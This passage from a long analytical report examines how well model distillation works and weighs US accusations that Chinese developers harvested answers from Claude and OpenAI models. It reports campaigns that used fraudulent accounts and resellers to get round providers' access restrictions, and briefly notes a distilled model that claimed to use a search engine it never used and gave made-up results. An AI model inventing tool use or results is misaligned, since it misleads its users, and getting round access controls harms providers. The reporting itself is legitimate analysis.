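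Hiding the traces therefore removes much of what a rival could gain in mathematics and science, but Zhang and colleagues found that a student model's developer can recover part of the lost benefit in other ways. Hiding them also doesn't protect answers that contain all the useful work. For example, a rival can run and test the Brazilian programmer's payment form without seeing how Codex fixed it.

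The results for programming are less clear. Training on full traces raised the Qwen student's LiveCodeBench score only from 28.9% to 33.2%, and it made a Llama student worse. The researchers suspect that examples written mainly in the style of mathematics were poorly suited to programming.

### Why the results changed between 2023 and 2025

The base models had improved. Most of the later experiments used Qwen2.5 models, which were much better at mathematics and programming than the first LLaMA models. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training on R1's full traces raised the Qwen student's JEEBench score by 15 points but a slightly larger Llama student's by only 7. Gudibande and colleagues were right to stress the base model, but by 2025 anyone could download a strong one.

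The teachers' answers had also changed. In 2023 ChatGPT gave finished answers, usually no more than a few paragraphs long, whereas R1 wrote reasoning traces of thousands of tokens that included failed attempts and corrections. With the same student model and questions, training on R1's answers with these traces raised the JEEBench score by 22 points compared with training on the answers alone.

The tests measured different things too. A model can solve an AIME problem by working for longer with methods it already knows, but working for longer won't supply a fact it doesn't know, such as who sang a particular song. The final student in *OpenThoughts* rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist knowledge in many subjects, it fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. A developer that reported only the first test would make distillation look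 much more powerful than one that reported only the second.

The older and newer results are compatible. Distillation helps most when the student model already has the necessary knowledge, the teacher's answers include its reasoning, and the test resembles the training examples. No experiment has varied all three together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the change since 2023.

### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

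A student model can learn more from a weaker teacher than from a stronger one. On the tests that Guha and colleagues used, R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model from Alibaba. But students trained on QwQ's answers scored higher than those trained on R1's, by 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this systematically at Apple, with models of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. In simplified form, their formula is

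student's loss = teacher's loss + G × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants estimated from the experiments. The second part of the formula is the student's shortfall, which shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains longer. But G grows as the teacher improves, at a rate that depends on how good the student would have become by itself.

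A better teacher therefore has a lower loss, but its student falls further short of it. Suppose one teacher has a loss of 2.5 and its student falls short by 0.1, so the student's loss is 2.6. A better teacher has a loss of 2.2, but the same student falls short by 0.5 and ends up at 2.7. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The student can't reproduce the better teacher's predictions closely enough to benefit from them.

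Busbridge and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary English text, so their formula doesn't directly predict what happens when a student trains on written answers. The capacity gap also depends on how far the teacher is ahead of the student, so it probably matters less for a large Chinese model learning from Claude than for the 7-billion-parameter students in most experiments.

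The teacher's writing style could be another reason. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compares teachers whose traces differ widely. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models write concisely, while R1 writes in more detail, and a student may learn more easily from one style than the other. QwQ's writing may also have been easier for the student in *OpenThoughts* to imitate because both models belong to the Qwen family.

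If weaker models are often good enough teachers, an American company can't protect itself just by withholding its best model. Cutting off access altogether would also achieve less, because a rival could learn from open models such as QwQ. A strong teacher is hard to replace only on problems that weaker models can't solve, because those models can't produce solutions to train on.

### How much computing power distillation saves

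Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could make up the difference by learning from their models. It suggests that distillation probably reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but by less than a factor of ten, and describes the evidence as "patchy".

Epoch AI studied the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained by distillation. It estimates that an undistilled model would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to match their scores on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their scores on MATH. Since the same models produced such different figures, the larger saving probably reflects the MATH test more than distillation in general.

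An endnote to the essay says that these student models were trained to match R1's probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes only fine-tuning on R1's written output. The comparison is therefore more relevant to a closed service than Epoch AI supposed, if the service shows its reasoning traces.

Epoch AI then looks for savings across a wider range of tests. Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Olmo 3 needed about a sixth as much as a model of the same size. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, and Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

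According to Epoch AI, OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from its larger ones. Judging by their speed, the mini models may have several times fewer parameters. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini about 56% of the time, when 50% would mean no preference. The difference is larger on other tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Unlike a rival, OpenAI also has full access to the larger models.

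If distillation cut the computing power needed to train a given model by two thirds, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could train a model that would otherwise need three tenths. The leader's effective advantage would fall from ten times to about 3.3 times. If distillation cut the requirement by four fifths, the advantage would fall to two times.

Even this may overstate the savings, because developers use only part of their computing power for the final training of a model. Epoch AI reports that most computing power goes to experiments, and that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If a developer used 20% of its computing power for final training and distillation cut that by two-thirds, the developer would save only about 13% of the total. Distillation could save more if it also reduced the number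 of experiments needed, for example by supplying training data that already works well, but Epoch AI didn't measure this.

When Busbridge and colleagues counted the computing power used to train the teacher, distilling a single student never produced a better model than using the whole computing budget to train the student directly. Given enough data or computing power, ordinary training always caught up with distillation, even when the teacher's training was not counted. Distillation therefore saves resources largely because someone else has already trained the teacher. This is why it matters more in competition between companies than inside one company, and why it is better for catching up than for taking the lead.

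### The argument from reinforcement learning

Epoch AI also warns that distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning. The researchers Nathan Lambert and Beren Millidge consider this the main reason to doubt that Chinese progress depends on distillation. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, makes the argument in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Millidge, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, makes it in a June 2026 essay.

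Both say that developers use distilled examples mainly to get a model started, in supervised fine-tuning or shortly before it. The largest improvements then come from reinforcement learning, where training on another model's answers can do harm. As developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, distillation accounts for less of the finished model's ability. Millidge therefore expects that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese developers much.

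Lambert also argues that using one of the strongest American models to grade attempts throughout reinforcement learning would cost too much and help too little. Lambert adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 or Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, though it could help their successors.

The best evidence for their position is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as the finished R1's 79.8%. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was well behind R1 in programming, but it had learned to reason without copying anyone's solutions in fine-tuning. This took training on about 5.3 million of its own attempts, 512 in each of 10,400 steps.

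The way DeepSeek scored those attempts shows why a good start still helps. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt received

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they get the same reward, so the model can't learn from that question which approach was better.

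Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a question on each attempt. In 16 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. To find 1,000 questions that it solves at least once, it would have to make about a million attempts on about 63,000 questions. If training on distilled examples first raises its chance per attempt to 5%, it solves more than half of the questions at least once and needs only about 29,000 attempts, which take about 1/35 of the computing power.

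A model that already succeeds fairly often gains much less from such a start. R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME. If every question were equally hard for it, it would have solved about 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Millidge says that getting these first successes is rarely the main difficulty, and that it is harder to build varied tasks with reliable scoring that a model can't cheat. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, where good base models already have some success.

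Small models seem to need training on another model's answers more than large ones do. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters, and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. It later had more success with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3%. Other teams got higher scores by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student. In tests by Guha and colleagues, two of the resulting models scored 71.0% and 68.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3% for the student itself.

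Distillation followed by reinforcement learning therefore did much better than reinforcement learning alone for models of this size, though the comparison is rough because the teams used different base models and training questions. The results also partly support Lambert and Millidge, since reinforcement learning added 17 to 20 points after the first round of distillation. But Guha and colleagues' own student model scored 69.0% with distillation alone, so better-chosen examples could raise scores about as much as the extra stage did.

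None of the published experiments described here compares frontier-sized models given the same reinforcement learning with and without distillation beforehand. Neither Lambert nor Millidge quantifies the difference, and both have a stake in the question. Lambert builds open models, and Millidge says Zyphra itself prefers to distil from models because it is much cheaper than hiring people.

Lambert does say that distillation is likely to be very useful when a developer moves into a field where its model is weak. The example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American developers are far ahead. A rival could collect a frontier model's solutions to such problems, fine-tune on them, and then continue with reinforcement learning. Without the fine-tuning, its own model might fail nearly every attempt.

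The growing importance of reinforcement learning could therefore make distilled examples more valuable to developers short of computing power, even as the examples contribute less to what the finished model can do.

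## What companies and governments report about distillation campaigns

American companies and the US government say that Chinese developers have collected a huge number of answers from American models. Anthropic has published the most detail, and its evidence that these developers used Claude heavily is fairly strong. No one has shown how much the collected answers improved any Chinese model.

### The accusations from 2025 to September 2026

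OpenAI made the first widely reported accusation. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained the model on ChatGPT, as FDD recounts in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI renewed the accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. A Reuters report in The News quotes OpenAI as saying that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions, and that the employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI did not say in the quoted passages how many answers DeepSeek had taken.

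Eleven days later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill in coding and in using software tools, while DeepSeek wanted its reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

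Google and xAI have also accused Chinese companies of distillation, according to congressional testimony by Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute. In April the White House made the same accusation in a memorandum on "adversarial distillation" by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls.

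In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. It said they had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Reuters described the letter in a report carried by Euronext.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger counts, totaling about 190 million across Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and the phone maker Xiaomi. The same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. It names six developers, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not mentioned.

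According to Anthropic and the agencies, the developers used resellers and false accounts, bought other people's conversations, and in some cases passed their own customers' requests to Claude.

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure is equivalent to about 640,000 exchanges a day. If it was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in the September count took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily use of Claude around the time Anthropic complained about it, or Anthropic missed many exchanges in its June count.

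### How much text this represents

Interconnects estimated the size of the February campaigns by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, that gives

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

The examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3 contained about 20 billion tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax would therefore have collected 8 to 20 times as much, which Interconnects considers enough to improve a model meaningfully. The table applies the same assumption to all of Anthropic's counts.

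| Developer | Disclosure | Period covered | Exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | 0.15 million | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February | Not stated | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
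| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121 to 303 billion |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 4 to 10 billion |

Interconnects judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. DeepSeek had used about 4.3 billion tokens, not much more than the highest estimate for those exchanges, to train the Qwen and Llama students that came close to R1 in mathematics. A similar amount of data could still have much less effect on DeepSeek's next model. The students were small, and most of their examples were worked solutions that DeepSeek had checked. In the campaign Anthropic described, DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and used Claude partly to grade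 answers and rewrite sensitive ones.

Anthropic's February figure for DeepSeek is out of date. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, about 80 times as many as it had reported in February. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, dismissed DeepSeek's numbers again in August, before Anthropic published the new count.

The assumed number of tokens per exchange may also be far higher than the number a student model could learn from. A coding agent typically resends the history of its task with every request. Suppose Claude repairs a program in 40 exchanges and writes 500 tokens in each. The exchanges might average 15,000 tokens, for a total of 600,000, but Claude would have written only 20,000 of them. At 1,000 new tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected about 16 billion tokens by February, slightly less than Olmo 3's set, and DeepSeek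 would have collected only 150 million.

The security agencies say the six developers took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". This is vague, but it seems closer to the lower estimate than to the trillions of tokens in the table.

### How Anthropic identified the developers

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a particular developer with high confidence by comparing internet addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and signs that accounts shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users behaving in the same way on their services. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to individual researchers. Details in the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

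This is good evidence that people at these companies used Claude, though outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of its own logs. In its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP broadly supports the accusations but cautions that the counts are minimums, that they cover different periods, and that nobody has independently verified them.

Deciding how many exchanges belong to each developer is harder. Resellers mix requests from many customers, including people in China who simply want to use Claude. In February Anthropic described a single reseller network with more than 20,000 accounts that carried traffic from both distillation and ordinary use. In September it found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's two main pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing everything those accounts sent to Alibaba would have inflated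 its count. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided the requests.

Heavy use of an account doesn't prove distillation either. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests in a day, or roughly 850 each. That is too many for a person to type into a chatbot, but one programmer's coding agent might send that many.

The reported number of exchanges could still be too low overall, because when a developer buys conversations from somebody else, the provider sees only the original user. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, acquired Claude conversations this way, but published no exchange count for SenseTime.

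### What the developers did with Claude

Not every exchange in a distillation campaign is necessarily used for training. Anthropic reports that over ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but it also benefited by giving paying customers better answers.

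Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, so it may have needed several exchanges to produce one usable example. It also had Claude write tasks and judge other models' answers. The security agencies say that Alibaba's staff used Claude to help build training environments and research the design of new models, and that MiniMax's programmers used it for everyday software work. An Alibaba engineer who asks Claude to find a bug in a training program may be helping to improve Qwen without distilling anything.

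Some of the evidence connects the answers to training. In February Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could presumably see what the work was for.

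Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning in training Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't explain how it knows which models were trained on which answers. It doesn't estimate how much any of them improved, saying only that its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and it gives no figures for those gains.

The Xiaomi case is the most relevant to the value of foreign users. Xiaomi saved conversations between its MiMo models and their users, then gave Claude the same problems and kept its answers for training. Many of the conversations came through services popular with programmers in the United States and Europe. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered one of its models for free partly to attract foreign developers whose requests it could use this way. Most of the activity began as the free trial was ending.

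If Anthropic is right, Xiaomi got realistic problems from its users abroad and good answers from an American competitor. Lambert says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part of building such a dataset. A company's foreign users and a rival's model may therefore be more useful together than separately. Xiaomi's users only had to bring problems that its own model couldn't solve well, and didn't need to rate or correct its answers.

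The traffic also revealed sensitive data to Anthropic. Requests forwarded by DeepSeek contained working passwords for a Russian government database, and those forwarded by Moonshot included surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The people who typed these requests almost certainly didn't know that an American company would receive them.

### The claim that distillation is the "critical core"

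The security agencies make a much stronger claim than Anthropic. They argue that the campaigns are so large and sophisticated that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, rather than a supplement to it.

The scale of the distillation campaigns shows that the companies thought the answers they collected were worth a lot of trouble, but not how good their models would have been without those answers. A developer could send Claude millions of requests and still get most of its progress from reinforcement learning, as Lambert believes the Chinese developers do. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

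The advisory's dates also raise doubts. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek had released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, so it could not have used either American model to train them.

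The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.2, which DeepSeek released in December 2025 and could have trained on answers from GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5. But DeepSeek would then have collected those answers after the period the agencies give, so either the dates or the list of models must still be wrong.

For the original R1, the list is even less convincing. Of the models on it, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1 came out, and none of these writes long reasoning traces. According to Interconnects, OpenAI complained in 2025 that DeepSeek had taken reasoning traces from its models. OpenAI's reasoning model at the time was o1, which isn't on the list. DeepSeek may well have trained R1 on some of OpenAI's answers, but the advisory doesn't identify a teacher model that could explain R1's reasoning.

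The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-3, which was long obsolete by mid-2025, and GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers as a free download. The agencies may have listed every American model they could connect with the company, whether or not it contributed much.

They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the answers, the omission hardly matters, since 10 billion tokens would cost less than $20,000 at $1.86 per million, the average price of closed models on OpenRouter in mid-2025. If they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself, the omitted cost could be very large, but they don't estimate it.

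### Did Claude Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful widely available model, on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios offered no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into K3. The security agencies repeated the distillation claim in September, saying Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

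Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusation political and reckless.

Xian's dates leave out an earlier period when Fable was available. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Gillibrand. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Moonshot could therefore have collected answers from Fable before 12 June, more than a month before K3 came out.

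That is too late to have shaped most of the training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, but a developer can add new examples during the last rounds of fine-tuning. MiniMax's reported switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that developers can collect such examples quickly. Judging by the dates alone, Fable could have made a small contribution to K3, but it is hard to believe that the contribution was decisive. Lambert thinks that Fable probably had no effect on K3.

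Anthropic's own report gives more reason to doubt the claim than the dates do. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. That case appears to be Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. Zhipu abandoned the attempt after Anthropic's safeguards got in the way. Anthropic says the requests Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Opus, an older and less capable line of models, and doesn't mention Moonshot using Fable.

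The agencies could have information that Anthropic lacks, such as details of conversations that Moonshot bought from resellers. But Anthropic has the logs, and it had strong reason to publicise a successful attack on its best public model if it had found one. Moonshot's use of Opus is much better documented, but Anthropic doesn't say which Kimi models were trained on Opus's answers. Its count for Moonshot also runs to the end of July, two weeks after K3's release.

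### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not immediately respond about the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Xian's post, one employee's response to one accusation, disputed that Moonshot had used Fable but left open whether the company had trained on other Claude models.

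In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. The second claim is correct, but the denial is hard to reconcile with published papers in which Chinese researchers describe training on OpenAI's answers.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where companies had stolen intellectual property. It made no concrete commitments. Martindale reported that by September Beijing was threatening countermeasures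 if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

The security agencies say the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. According to AsiaOne, Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

Chinese commentators have focused on the motives behind the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, the former head of a SenseTime research institute. Tian called Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back China's development. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of training on purchased Claude conversations.

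Much of the argument is about whether to call distillation "theft". Several of the experts Shen quotes point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and that distillation is not illegal in itself. Breaking a provider's terms is a breach of contract, and opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud regardless of how the customer uses the answers. A reader could therefore accept all of Anthropic's evidence about false accounts and still reject the White House's description of K3 as stolen technology.

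### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic competes with these companies, which usually charge much less. Its reports give customers reasons to distrust these competitors, including the claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent private conversations to a third party without telling users. Some of these warnings may be fair, but they are also useful to Anthropic in selling its own models.

Anthropic has a further interest because it supports American limits on chip exports to China, and rapid Chinese progress might suggest that the limits aren't working. In February the company argued that this progress depended in significant part on copying American models, and that copying at scale also requires advanced chips. On that view, the success of Chinese models isn't a reason to abandon the limits. But the limits also give Chinese developers a stronger motive to distil. Interconnects expects limits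 on chip sales to accomplish far more than attempts to stop distillation.

The accusations also reflect badly on Anthropic. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune while investors were considering the company's planned share sale, linked the dispute with Alibaba to whether a frontier developer can defend its lead. By reporting 151 million exchanges from one rival, Anthropic admitted that its controls had failed to stop them. This admission makes it less likely that the company invented the story to impress investors.

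The Trump administration wanted to justify tighter chip controls and possible sanctions on Chinese developers, and a finding that distillation is the core of China's AI industry supports both. The agencies' advisory may not be independent confirmation of the companies' claims, because American providers are an obvious source for much of what the agencies know, and Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities. Where the advisory goes beyond Anthropic's account, as it does on Fable and K3, the agencies have published nothing that would let outsiders check it.

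## Evidence in research papers and in the models themselves

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, but they can read Chinese researchers' papers and test the models that Chinese developers have released. The papers show that some Chinese researchers, including staff at Alibaba, trained models on answers from OpenAI's models. Tests of the models are harder to interpret, because training on text from the web can also make one model resemble another.

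### What Chinese researchers say they did

Reuters' November 2026 review of more than 300 papers, patents and other records found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. Companies had written software to automate it and employed specialists to prepare the training material, according to AsiaOne. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and can then reuse it in training as often as they like.

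Ten weeks after OpenAI announced its first o1 models, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in *O1 Replication Journey* that they had trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen math model on tens of thousands of o1's solutions. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) explains that OpenAI showed only summaries of o1's reasoning, so the Shanghai team prompted o1-mini, a smaller version, to expand them.

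The student solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, one more than OpenAI's o1-preview. The paper's title describes this as surpassing o1-preview, but the student's teacher, o1-mini, solved 21. The results also don't include the Qwen model's score before distillation, so it is unclear how much o1's answers raised it.

The team then tested whether o1's mathematical reasoning would help a general model with other subjects. They selected about 5,000 of the answers, had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese, and assembled 10,750 examples in the two languages. The table shows how Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored before and after training on them.

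| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning questions from Auto-J, scored by experts | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning questions from LIMA, scored by experts | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Short factual questions in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| General factual questions in Chinese | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety (WildSafety) | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The new model gave fuller and better organised answers but had gained no knowledge, much like the models trained on ChatGPT's output in 2023. Its answers sometimes described using a search engine when it had not, and included made-up results.

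Huang and colleagues complained that other teams were distilling o1 without admitting it. They scored several attempts to reproduce o1 for openness, giving DeepSeek's R1-Lite 20 points out of 100 and Moonshot's k0-math 16. A low score means only that a developer disclosed little about its methods, not that it distilled. Because some developers disclose so little, published papers are a biased sample. University researchers have reason to describe their methods, but a company that broke OpenAI's terms to train its best model would want to hide that.

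Alibaba's researchers were unusually open about some smaller models. In *DistilQwen2.5*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Alibaba's own Qwen-Max to process Chinese text and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o for other languages. These models wrote new requests based on existing ones, answered them, rewrote weak examples, chose the most useful ones and checked the facts. For instance, a request for an overview of Newton's first law might lead to a new one about Kepler's third law.

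The team trained Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on the resulting written examples, and then trained them to match the probabilities of larger Qwen models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models answer general requests, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.4 to 34.8 after the first stage and to 34.9 after the second. Almost all of the gain came from the written examples. Qwen-Max supplied some of these, so OpenAI's share is unknown.

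This is a modest improvement to small models that Alibaba had already finished training. The paper is good evidence that Alibaba's staff trained models on OpenAI's output, but not that Alibaba's largest models depended on that output.

### Small models for military use

Reuters published a review of more than 80 military-related papers and patents in July 2026. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, analysed over 60 of them, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Cheung concluded that the researchers behind them were systematically capturing Western models' reasoning for use in surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions.

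In one paper, researchers at PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work on classified code inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring and censorship.

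Other papers in the review used distillation to shrink image-recognition models so they could run on drones or on equipment at sea. AsiaOne doesn't mention an American teacher model for these. Researchers were compressing image models this way long before ChatGPT, so the total of 80 papers overstates how often the Chinese military learned from American language models.

A program that sorts social media posts into a few categories can be trained on examples written by an old, cheap model. A frontier model needs far more training because it has to write software, solve scientific problems and answer questions on almost any subject. Thinking Machines, an American developer, trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning. Even at 8,000 tokens each, the 10,750 examples from Shanghai would total 86 million tokens, or about 1/500,000 of that amount. Fine-tuning examples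 have much more effect per token than the earlier training data, but mostly by drawing on what a model has already learned.

SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), in its account of the military review, credited distillation with producing Chinese models that match the best American ones. The papers don't show that. The small models still matter for security because GPT-3.5 was good enough to help make one, and once a military unit has trained such a model, OpenAI can't switch it off by closing an account.

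### American developers that learn from Chinese models

Distillation also runs from Chinese models to American ones. Thinking Machines confirms on its website that it began fine-tuning its model Inkling on examples written by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places this in the final phase of training, but it was only the start of that phase. Most of the phase's computing power went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made over 30 million attempts at tasks.

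Inkling roughly matched or beat Kimi K2.5 on many tests. It scored 29.7% on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, against Kimi's 29.4%, though Kimi did better when both could use tools. In one safety test, Inkling resisted 78% of attempts to get help with weapons or violence, compared with 54% for Kimi. A developer can therefore learn from a model with weak safeguards and still add stronger ones.

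Thinking Machines says that the initial fine-tuning used a small fraction of the computing power. That doesn't show how much Kimi's answers helped, because a good start can save a model many failed attempts in reinforcement learning. The company also took much of Inkling's internal design from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had published. Cursor built its coding model directly on Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder.

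Sequoia Capital points out that Thinking Machines could legally learn from Kimi but not from Claude or GPT. If Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot are right, some of Claude's abilities may have reached American developers through Kimi. Inkling could then behave like Claude in some ways even if Thinking Machines never trained on Claude's answers. That possibility makes it harder to trace which earlier models a model learned from.

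### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

The best-known trace of distillation is a model identifying itself as a different model. Claude's answers sometimes include the sentence "I am Claude", and a student model trained on enough of them may learn to produce it too. Users said that Kimi tended to identify itself as Anthropic's model, but RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) reported in July that it no longer did.

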